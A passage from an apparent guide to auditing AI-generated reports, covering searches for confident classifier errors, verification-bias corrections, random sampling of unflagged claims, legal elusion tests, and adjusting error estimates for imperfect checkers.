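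The search is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best next step without planning further ahead. For each unchecked prediction, it multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the utility that finding one would add, and it picks the prediction with the highest product. The estimated chance starts from the classifier's confidence and changes with the results in each group:

estimated chance = (λ × starting chance + errors found in the group) ÷ (λ + checks in the group)

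The number λ sets how many checks it takes to outweigh the starting estimate.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt Lakkaraju and colleagues' four datasets and found that their own search achieved 24% to 46% more utility than the bandit. On average, it achieved 60.9% of the utility that a greedy search would achieve if it already knew where all the errors were. The bandit was designed for a different goal, so its lower score on this measure isn't surprising.

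A later test casts doubt on how much the search contributes. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2019), Maurer and Bennette ran the search on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four datasets. Checking the least confident predictions first achieved more coverage utility than the search in every dataset, whereas Bansal and Weld had found the opposite. Maurer and Bennette attribute this result to the utility formula, which rewards finding errors near confident predictions, even if the errors themselves had fairly low confidence. Low-confidence errors are easier to find, so a method can achieve high utility by finding them.

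The idea of coverage is still useful to a reviewer, even if the formula isn't. If a reviewer finds three wrong dates from one source, it usually makes sense to make the next few checks elsewhere, unless they plan to check everything from that source.

### Looking for counterexamples to a rule

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined an algorithm with human invention. Their program first learns short rules that describe when a classifier is confident. For a classifier of film reviews, a rule might be that a review with the word "best" and without the word "bad" is positive. The program then shows a worker a rule and a review that fits it, and the worker does one of three things:

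- If the review is actually negative, the worker reports a confident error.
- If it is positive, the worker rewrites it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule. "The best part was the walk home" would do.
- If the worker can't think of a way to do this, the worker rejects the task.

A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next. The researchers tested the method on film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages that might be spam, using training data they had deliberately biased. They scored it by errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions. It beat Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit by 67.5% on the film reviews, 32.1% on the food reviews and 68.5% on the text messages.

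The rules seem to have produced much of the gain. Without them, workers did far worse on two of the three datasets. The exception was the film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly, with a precision of 60.7%. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with the bandit.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because workers could invent new errors while the older method could find only those already in the test set. A reviewer needs to find the errors already in a report, so invented examples are useful only as hints. But the rules transfer well. A reviewer can look through the unflagged claims, describe what they have in common, and ask how a claim could fit that description and still be false. For instance, if nearly every exact figure from an official source gets a low risk score, the reviewer can look for figures taken from the wrong year's column or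 from an edition that the source has since revised.

### Errors beyond the expected number

Maurer and Bennette object to the goal of all these searches. Even a well-calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, so a reviewer who checks 100 predictions at 95% confidence and finds five errors has shown only that the confidence was accurate. They argue that reviewers should instead look for places where errors are more common than the confidence implies.

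To measure this, they divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

standardized discovery ratio = errors found ÷ Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum runs over the predictions checked. For 100 predictions at 95% confidence, it is 100 × 0.05 = 5.

| Predictions checked | Expected errors | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 95% confidence | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 at 95% confidence | 5 | 15 | 3 |
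| 100 at 70% confidence | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The search in the last row found the most errors but revealed nothing about the system that its confidence hadn't already shown. Small departures from 1 can also be due to chance. If the system's 95% confidence is accurate and the errors are independent, a random sample of 100 predictions will still contain ten or more errors about 3% of the time.

Maurer and Bennette also designed a search for excess errors. It gives a reward of ln(1 ÷ (1 − confidence)) for each error, which is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 1.2 at 70%. It subtracts a penalty when the errors found are far from the other predictions. After each check, it uses a logistic regression to re-estimate where errors are likely. On the cat and dog photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two sets of film text, all the methods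 did about equally well.

The logarithm weakens the correction. If the confidence is accurate, a check at 95% confidence earns 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 on average and one at 70% earns 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.36, so the search would still favour less confident predictions. A reward of 1 ÷ (1 − confidence) would earn exactly 1 on average wherever the confidence is accurate, and more than 1 only where the system is overconfident.

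In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) used the ratio to test the earlier methods on three sets of images. They first calibrated each classifier so that the searches wouldn't just detect general overconfidence. On photographs of pets (cats and dogs) and footwear, the methods of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld had ratios close to 1. On faces, the ratio was nearly 2, but random checking did about as well because the classifier was badly overconfident there. Many of the errors that the earlier methods found may therefore have been ones that the confidence scores already implied.

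Their own method measures how much a program has to alter an image before the classifier changes its answer. It then checks the images that needed much less alteration than others classified with the same confidence. On the cat and dog images, it found four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 checks and more than twice as many in 50. The researchers tested it only on images. A rough equivalent for text would be to measure how little rewording it takes to change a model's answer, but that would miss errors the model repeats under every rewording.

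Whether the objection matters depends on what the reviewer wants. A wrong dosage is just as harmful if it was one of the five expected errors, so a reviewer correcting a report should count every error. The ratio is more useful for deciding where to check next. If a group has far more errors than its confidence implies, those errors probably share a cause, so the group's remaining claims are worth checking.

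### Systematic failures of language models

Recent studies of language models support the assumption that errors cluster, especially the persistent ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) filled question templates with every possible value and recorded which values made a model fail. A few values accounted for a large share of the failures. On a scale where 0 means failures are spread evenly over the values, most of the highest scores reached 0.9. Failures that persisted across repeated samples were even more concentrated, so a search by group may work best on the errors that repetition can't detect.

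Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, built a search that moves from one error to similar material. It starts with 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs. GPT-4o writes questions about each paragraph, and the model under test answers them. If the model gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, the search finds other paragraphs with similar meaning and tests 40 of them. It stops using a paragraph as a starting point if the paragraphs it leads to turn out to be easy for the model.

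Across eight models, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method that builds difficult tests topic by topic. When random paragraphs replaced the similarity search, the error rate barely rose as the search went on, so the gain seems to come from following the errors. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them. Writing 20,000 questions cost about $30 per model.

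*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between exploring new topics and writing variations on questions the model got wrong. It chooses among branches of the search with a score much like the bandit's, adding each branch's failure rate so far to a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. It then groups the failures by subject and by how the model went wrong. The table compares the number of groups it found for four models with the failures on existing benchmarks.

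| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 18 |

The program describes a group by comparing failures at its edge with the most similar questions the model got right, which shows where the weakness ends. But for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures didn't fit any group. If the same is true of errors in reports, a search by group will miss many of them.

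Both of these searches look for wrong answers in general and don't report how confident the model was, so some of the errors would have had high risk scores anyway. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) identifies a kind of claim for which the usual signals are weak. It tested questions about terms that a document defines in its own way, such as a common word with a special meaning in a contract, without giving the model the definition. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement across ten samples had an AUROC of only 0.616. This fell to 0.557 when the term was a common word with a new meaning, because the model could rely on the ordinary meaning. A second system, Jev, reports a confidence score for its own answers. That score had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66 without the definition, but flagged errors well once Jev had it. A reviewer of a report on contracts or regulations could therefore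 group all the claims that depend on defined terms and check whether the system had the definitions.

### Searching a long report

A reviewer doesn't need any of these programs to search a report of a few hundred claims. The following procedure uses the same ideas.

1. **Group the unflagged claims by type and source.** Claims belong together if one mistake could have affected them all, such as figures from the same table, rules from the same website or conversions from the same currency.
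2. **Check a few claims from each group**, chosen at random within the group. Small groups with a plausible common fault, such as an old source, deserve more.
3. **When an error appears, work out its cause.** A wrong figure might come from reading thousands as millions, for example, or from using an old edition.
4. **Check every claim that the same cause could have affected.** This may not be exactly the original group. If the system misread the units in one table, other tables from the same publisher belong in the sweep, including any outside the group, while a quotation from the same document may not.
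5. **Check a few claims just outside the swept group**, to see whether the fault ends there.

Suppose the reviewer of the 400-claim report has time for extra checks after finishing the 80 flagged claims. The reviewer sorts the 320 unflagged claims into six groups and checks three from each, 18 in total. The nine errors are distributed as follows, though the reviewer doesn't know this.

| Group of unflagged claims | Claims | Errors | Chance that three checks find an error |
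|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from the latest annual report | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Figures from a 2019 market survey | 24 | 5 | 52% |
| Names and dates from news articles | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Rules from a regulator's website | 36 | 2 | 16% |
| Findings from research papers | 50 | 1 | 6% |
| Statements with no source | 80 | 1 | 4% |

A reviewer who sweeps every group in which an error appears will make 40 checks on average and find about three of the nine errors, while 40 random checks would find about one. The advantage comes almost entirely from the market survey, where five errors share a cause. If the nine errors fell at random across the groups, sweeping would do no better than random checking.

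The number of errors found depends heavily on luck, which the average doesn't show. In 48% of cases, all three claims checked from the market survey would be correct, and the reviewer would move on and miss all five errors. Checking six claims instead of three would reduce this to 20%. A reviewer who already suspects a source should therefore check more of its claims at the start.

Checking every claim in a large group may take too much work to justify after a single error, which could be an isolated slip. Bansal and Weld's formula for the estimated chance of error gives a rough guide. Suppose the reviewer starts by assuming that 2.8% of the claims in any group are wrong and sets λ to 5. One error in three checks raises the estimate for that group to (5 × 0.028 + 1) ÷ (5 + 3), or about 14%. The next seven checks there should find about one error, whereas random checks among the unflagged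 claims find about one in 36. If those seven claims are all correct, the estimate falls to about 8%, and the reviewer may prefer to try another group. When the cause is clear and could affect every claim, as with misread units, it makes sense to check them all without using the formula.

The reviewer should compare the number of errors found with the number expected. If the 24 claims from the market survey had an average confidence of 98%, the reviewer would expect about 0.5 errors. Finding five, roughly ten times as many, is a good reason to distrust anything else the system took from the same survey, including claims in other reports.

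### Why the errors found are not a rate

A guided search targets claims that are likely to be wrong, so the error rate among the claims it checks doesn't apply to the rest. Suppose the initial samples in the example turn up an error only in the market survey, and the reviewer then checks the rest of the survey's claims. The reviewer has now checked 39 claims and found five errors, or 12.8%. At that rate, the other 281 unflagged claims would contain 36 more errors, but they contain only four. Likewise, the 38% error rate in Song and colleagues' search and the 27% rate in *Beat the Machine* don't show how often the systems fail in ordinary use.

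A search that finds no errors can also mislead, by making the unflagged claims seem more reliable than they are. In the example, the unflagged claims contain nine errors, but there is still a 36% chance that all 18 claims checked initially are correct. The reviewer may have been unlucky, or may have grouped the claims in a way unrelated to the cause of the errors.

The ratio of found to expected errors doesn't solve this. Bennette and colleagues prove that an expected ratio above 1 implies overconfidence somewhere, but their proof holds only for a random sample. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and five are wrong, all of them white dogs classified as cats. A search that learns to pick out pale animals might find all five errors in ten checks. The expected number is 0.5, so the ratio would be 10. The search would have found a real weakness, but the system's 95% confidence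 would still be accurate for the 100 predictions as a whole.

To estimate how many errors remain, the reviewer needs a separate random sample of the unflagged claims. This sample is best drawn before the search begins, so that what the search finds can't influence which claims it includes.

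## Estimating the errors left among unflagged claims

A reviewer who checks only flagged claims won't find the errors that triage missed, so triage's recall will look like 100%. In the 400-claim report, triage flagged 15 errors and missed nine, so its true recall is 62.5%. Medical statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who screened positive, which makes the screening test seem to miss almost no cases.

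If none of the 320 unflagged claims are checked, they could contain anywhere from 0 to 320 errors, so recall could be anywhere from 4.5% (15 ÷ 335) to 100%.

### Correcting for verification bias

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening study in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Only some then have a biopsy, which settles whether they have the disease.

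| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 66.7 | 50 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, 50 of them in patients with abnormal scans, so the scan's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) seems to be 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of the others, so the count leaves out most of the cancers that the scan missed. The correction applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. This gives an estimated 66.7 cancers in patients with abnormal scans and 50 in the others, which lowers the sensitivity to 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 50), or 57%.

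Partial checking distorts recall but need not distort the estimated error rate among unflagged claims. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a test that detects 80 of the 100 cases of a disease among 1,000 people. Suppose doctors verify all 170 positive results and a tenth of the 830 negative ones. They will find about two of the 20 missed cases, so sensitivity will appear to be 80 ÷ 82, or 98%, rather than 80%. The error rate among the negative results they verified, 2 in 83, still matches the rate among all negative results, 20 in 830.

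The correction assumes that the verified negatives are typical of all the negatives. Alonzo also describes a study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors verified the diagnosis for 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive and 28 of the 407 who tested negative. The test's sensitivity was 74% among the verified patients and 24% after correction. If doctors chose those 28 patients because they had other signs of disease, the remaining 379 were probably healthier, which would make 24% too low. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%.

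Random selection removes this doubt. It is often impossible with patients, since few healthy people would agree to an invasive test, but a reviewer can easily choose claims at random.

### Sampling the unflagged claims

1. **Finish triage.** The reviewer settles which claims are flagged and numbers all the others.
2. **Draw the sample with a random number generator.** Choosing claims that look suspicious or are quick to check would make the sample unrepresentative.
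3. **Hide the risk scores from the checker.** It helps to mix the sampled claims with flagged ones, because a checker who knows that triage passed a claim may read it less carefully.
4. **Check every claim in the sample.** If the checker can't settle a claim, it stays in the sample, and the reviewer calculates the results twice, counting it once as right and once as wrong.
5. **Calculate the estimates and their intervals.** The formulas are below.

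Let *N* be the number of unflagged claims, *n* the number sampled, *k* the number of errors in the sample, and *F* the number of errors found among the flagged claims. Then

unflagged error rate ≈ *k* ÷ *n*

errors among the unflagged claims ≈ *N* × *k* ÷ *n*

triage recall ≈ *F* ÷ (*F* + *N* × *k* ÷ *n*)

The last formula is the Begg and Greenes correction for a case in which the reviewer has checked every flagged claim.

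Suppose the reviewer checks a random 100 of the 320 unflagged claims and finds three errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, which implies 9.6 errors among the 320. Triage flagged 15 errors, so its estimated recall is 15 ÷ 24.6, or 61%, close to the true 62.5%. A reviewer who didn't scale the three errors up to all 320 claims would calculate recall as 15 ÷ 18, or 83%.

The estimate of 9.6 errors needs an interval, because another random sample could easily have contained one error or five. If the pile holds *M* errors, the chance that the sample contains exactly *j* of them is

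C(*M*, *j*) × C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *j*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and spreadsheets have a function for it. The reviewer tries each possible value of *M* and keeps it if a sample would have more than a 2.5% chance of containing three or fewer errors and more than a 2.5% chance of containing three or more. With 24 errors in the pile, three or fewer would turn up in 2.8% of samples, and with 25 errors, in 2.1%. The upper limit is therefore 24. The lower limit is three, the number already found.

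The 95% interval runs from 3 to 24 errors, or from 0.9% to 7.5% of the unflagged claims. Recall is therefore between 38% (15 of 39 errors) and 83% (15 of 18). The usual "plus or minus" formula would put the error rate between −0.3% and 6.3%, but an error rate can't be negative.

Correcting the three errors found in the sample reduces the number left in the report. The 220 claims still unread contain an estimated 6.6 errors, with an interval from 0 to 21, and the true number is six.

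The next table gives the results for other samples of 100. Its second column shows how often each would occur if the pile contains nine errors. When a sample contains no errors, it gives only an upper limit.

| Errors in the sample | Chance | Estimated errors in the pile (95% interval) | Estimated recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0 (at most 7) | 100% (at least 68%) |
| 1 | 14% | 3.2 (1–15) | 82% (50–94%) |
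| 2 | 26% | 6.4 (2–19) | 70% (44–88%) |
| 3 | 27% | 9.6 (3–24) | 61% (38–83%) |
| 4 | 19% | 12.8 (5–28) | 54% (35–75%) |
| 5 | 8% | 16 (7–32) | 48% (32–68%) |

One error more or less in the sample can change the estimated recall by as much as 18 percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases among the patients it verified and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40. The precision of a recall estimate therefore depends mainly on how many missed errors the sample contains.

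AUROC is just as unstable when estimated from partly verified data. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.75 and verified 10% of them, mostly those with high scores. Even after correction, the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A fully verified study of about 100 people would have been as precise.

Recall estimates from small samples also tend to be too high. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which the true recall is 25% but the estimates average 31%. For the 400-claim report, the average over all possible samples of 100 is 64.7%, only slightly above the true 62.5%. The bias is worse when samples are small and errors are rare, because many samples then contain no errors and give an estimate of 100%. As Webber points out, people who evaluate their own work from the estimate alone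 therefore have an incentive to check as little as possible. Reporting the interval removes that incentive, since a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

Webber's paper is also useful when there are too many flagged claims to check them all. The number of errors among them is then an estimate too, and the interval for recall has to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. Webber recommends simulating many plausible error counts for the flagged and the unflagged claims, computing the recall for each pair of counts, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

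### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample does not mean a clean pile. If a share *p* of a large pile is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be 9 or 10 errors among 320 claims.

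The rule slightly overstates the limit for a pile this small, because the reviewer has read almost a third of it. The hypergeometric formula gives the exact limit. If the pile held eight errors, a sample of 100 would miss them all 4.8% of the time, and if it held seven, 7.0% of the time, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that there are at most seven. The pile in the example actually holds nine, so a reviewer who drew a clean sample, which would happen 3% of the time, would wrongly conclude that it held at most seven.

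It takes many checks to show that an error rate is low. The table gives the number needed to rule out a given error rate in a large set of claims with 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if all are clean | Checks needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The reviewer has to choose between the two columns before starting. If a reviewer plans 299 checks, finds an error at the 250th and then extends the sample to 473, they have had two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95%.

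Once a pile is large, its size barely affects these numbers. Showing that fewer than 1% of a million claims are wrong takes 299 clean checks, the same as for 50,000. A small pile needs fewer. For the 320 unflagged claims, a rate below 1% means at most three errors, and 168 clean checks would establish that, although this is more than half the pile.

Failing this test doesn't prove that the error rate is above the permitted 1%, because piles with lower error rates often fail too. If 0.5% of the claims in a large pile are wrong, the chance that 299 checks all find no errors is only 22%.

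Many reviewers can't make even 100 extra checks. Checking 20 claims is better than checking none, but even if all 20 are correct, there could still be as many as 43 errors among the 320 claims. A reviewer who handles many reports from one system can check 30 unflagged claims from each and pool the results. Ten reports would provide 300 checks, enough to say something useful about the system. The result is an average over the ten reports, so it could hide one bad report, and it may not apply to reports on a new subject.

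### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have used this kind of sample for years. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. A company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers select documents using search terms or a program that ranks them by likely relevance, and read only those. The rest form the null set, the equivalent of the unflagged claims. *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a 2018 federal court opinion, defines elusion as the fraction of documents identified as non-relevant that are in fact relevant. In an elusion test, lawyers estimate this fraction by reading a random sample of the null set.

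A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Philip Favro, a specialist the court had appointed to settle disputes about evidence, described the test in July 2023 in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents from a set of searches. It then read 2,397 documents from the null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro notes that parties sometimes agree to stop searching if the rate is below a benchmark such as 2%, and this rate was far below that.

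But the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, nearly ten times as many as the searches had produced. The sample contained only two relevant documents, so the exact interval is very wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000. Deal Genius had produced other emails earlier in the case, so its overall recall was better than this comparison suggests.

O2COOL then proposed one more search, which found 28 documents, all relevant. Favro saw their absence from the sample as a reason to doubt the test. This is weak evidence, because a properly drawn sample of that size would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time. Favro's better reason for calling the rate potentially misleading was that Deal Genius had put entire mailboxes into the null set, including years the case didn't cover. Irrelevant emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number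 of missed documents. In the end, Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

The same thing can happen with claims. If a reviewer also counted 320 trivial statements, such as section titles and the names of well-known cities, the unflagged error rate in the 400-claim report would fall from 2.8% to 1.4%, but the report would still contain nine missed errors.

A low elusion rate can go with poor recall even without padding, because the rate doesn't depend on how many relevant documents the review found. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, compares two collections of 150,000 documents in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. In both, lawyers leave 100,000 documents unread, sample 383 of them and find five relevant ones.

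| | Relevant documents common | Relevant documents rare |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found by the review | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 5 of 383 | 5 of 383 |
| Estimated number missed (95% interval) | 400–3,000 | 400–3,000 |
| Recall | 91–99% | 57–91% |

Each end of the recall range is the number found divided by the sum of the number found and one of the limits for the number missed. Both reviews had the same elusion test result, but only the first clearly did well. Errors in AI output are usually rare, so triage resembles the second collection more than the first.

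In a 2026 study, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry, one with generative AI and one with a human team guided by a ranking program. A legal expert's blind reading of a random 1,000 documents put recall at 88% for the AI and 64% for the team. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives their elusion rates as 1% and 3%. A reader who saw only the elusion rates would probably think both reviews were excellent.

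The team's elusion test had suggested a recall of 100%. It sampled only the documents that the ranking program had discarded, so it could not detect relevant documents that people had read and wrongly rejected. For a similar reason, the court in a lawsuit over insulin prices refused in 2025 to accept an elusion sample alone, as ACEDS reports in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. It ordered samples of the documents reviewers had accepted, the documents they had rejected, and the documents nobody had read. The equivalent in triage is to recheck some flagged claims as well, since checkers also make mistakes.

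### Choosing a sample size and a stopping point

A reviewer who wants to show that recall is adequate can start from a target recall and work out how many unread documents to sample. In *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, ACEDS does this for the collection with 4,000 relevant documents found. A recall of at least 75% allows at most 1,333 missed documents, or 1.33% of the 100,000 unread. If lawyers expect the true rate to be about half that, they need to read 1,078 of the unread documents and find no more than seven relevant ones. In the example they find three, which puts recall between 83% and 99%.

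For the 400-claim report, a recall of 75% allows five missed errors, because the 15 errors found would be 75% of 20. To show that the unflagged claims contain no more than five errors, a reviewer would have to check 125 of them and find no errors. The unflagged claims actually contain nine, so a sample of 125 would include three or four on average, and the reviewer would rightly conclude that 75% recall had not been shown.

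A test that requires a clean sample needs the fewest documents but is also the strictest. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* gives rules of thumb for sample size based on prevalence, the share of all documents that are relevant. Estimating recall by ordinary random sampling takes about 400 ÷ prevalence documents, while a test that requires a clean sample takes about 12 ÷ prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, that is 40,000 documents compared with 1,200.

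The 12 follows from the rule of three if the target is 75% recall. A review that just meets this target misses a quarter of the relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the missed documents make up 0.25% of it, and 3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200. But a review with 90% recall, well above the target, misses 0.1% of the collection, and there is only a 30% chance that 1,200 random documents include none of those it missed. Dimm warns that such tests are likely to fail adequate reviews, and proposes testing in several stages instead.

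It is also a mistake to keep recalculating recall from one sample and stop as soon as the figure is high enough. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) give a simple example in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. The lawyers mark ten documents at random, read through the collection, and stop when they reach the fifth marked one. On average they will have read only 5/11 of the collection, or about 45%. When chance puts the marked documents early in the order, the sample overstates recall and the rule stops the review too soon.

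A reviewer working down a list of risk scores would make the same mistake by stopping as soon as the estimated recall reached 75%. The reviewer can avoid this by fixing the number of flagged claims in advance or by drawing a fresh sample after stopping.

No court ruling sets a standard threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues complain that federal courts have said too little about what counts as a successful review for lawyers to judge their own work. The right threshold for a report depends on how much harm its errors could do, and the reviewer should write that threshold down before seeing the sample.

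### A blind check of 100 accepted claims in cardiology

Few studies of AI fact-checking sample the claims that the checker accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) is one that does. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with passages from the guidelines and sent back for rewriting any claim it classified as contradicted. Three runs with each of four methods for retrieving the passages produced 1,920 answers.

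On the first pass, the smaller model flagged 606 claims, and the researchers judged 284 of them to be real errors. To estimate how many errors the model had missed, they had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 of the claims it had accepted. GPT-5.4 agreed with 289 and disputed 11. A practising doctor then checked all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict.

| | GPT-5.4 agreed | GPT-5.4 disputed | Total |
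|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims | 289 | 11 | 300 |
| Claims the doctor checked | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Claims the doctor found wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Accepted claims represented by each check | 3.25 | 1 | |
| Estimated wrong claims | 6.5 | 3 | 9.5 |

Five of the 100 claims were wrong, but 5% is too high an estimate for accepted claims in general. Disputed claims were 11% of the doctor's sample and only 3.7% of the 300, and they were wrong far more often than the rest. The correction multiplies the error rate in each group by the group's share of the 300:

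(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%

The last row of the table gives the same result by counting, since 9.5 is 3.2% of 300. By Masimov and colleagues' own numbers, the unweighted figure would be 1.6 times too high, not about three times as they write.

The 95% interval for the weighted rate runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. Applying the rate to all 14,274 accepted claims gives an estimate of 452 errors, with an interval from 95 to 963. The same answers went through all four retrieval methods, so many of these errors would be repeats, and the number of distinct errors is probably much smaller. One doctor did all the checking, and the result applies only to these questions and guidelines.

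All five errors were small departures from the guidelines rather than inventions. Two answers gave the same wrong heart-rate threshold, 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another error presented a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, which is stronger. A reader without the guideline open would be unlikely to notice either mistake.

The model's recall was probably poor, even though its miss rate was only 3.2%. If the 284 real errors it flagged and the estimated 452 it accepted come from the same pass, it caught about 39% of all errors. That share ranges from 23% to 75% across the interval for the missed errors.

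Verification bias also affects the study's most prominent result. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors in claims that the model still rejected at the end. 452 errors in accepted claims across 1,920 answers would be about 24 per 100 answers.

With the same weighting, a reviewer can check a larger share of suspicious claims without biasing the estimate. Suppose the reviewer of the 400-claim report distrusts the 2019 market survey, which supplied 24 of the unflagged claims. The reviewer decides in advance to check a random 12 of those and a random 88 of the other 296, and finds three errors in the first group and one in the second. Each checked survey claim represents two claims, and each of the other checked claims represents about 3.4. The estimate for all 320 unflagged claims is 3 × 2 + 1 × 3.4, or 9.4 errors.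 Treating the 100 checks as one simple random sample would give 12.8.

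## Correcting the estimate for faulty, dependent and clustered checks

The sampling formulas above assume that the checker judges every sampled claim correctly. If the checker misses errors or rejects true claims, the count will be wrong however carefully the reviewer drew the sample.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a checker's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the checker reports as wrong, and specificity is the share of right claims that the checker accepts. The reported error rate mixes real errors with false alarms:

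reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker reports three errors in a random 100 of the 320 unflagged claims.

| Checker | Calculation | Estimated true rate | Errors among the 320 |
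|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.03 ÷ 1 | 3% | 9.6 |
| Catches 60% of errors, no false alarms | 0.03 ÷ 0.60 | 5% | 16 |
| Catches 60% of errors, false alarms on 2% of right claims | 0.01 ÷ 0.58 | 1.7% | 5.5 |

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, about two of the three reported errors would be false alarms, because right claims greatly outnumber wrong ones. False alarms matter more when the reported rate is low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. For a checker with those figures, the formula corrects a reported rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged.

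The easiest way to deal with false alarms is to have a second person re-examine every reported error, which takes little work when there are only three. If the second person is reliable, the reviewer can then set specificity to 1 and correct only for missed errors.

The formula gives an impossible negative rate when the reported rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative values for three of the four corrected rates on a film catalogue, where the checker's specificity was estimated from only three labelled items.

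The formula also doesn't help when a check reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI ordering assistant for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judging model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so none of the notes affected the result. A reviewer should therefore test the whole checking procedure, through to the final count.

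Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and the interval has to allow for that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. For error rates it becomes

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*w* + (1 − θ)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*r*] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

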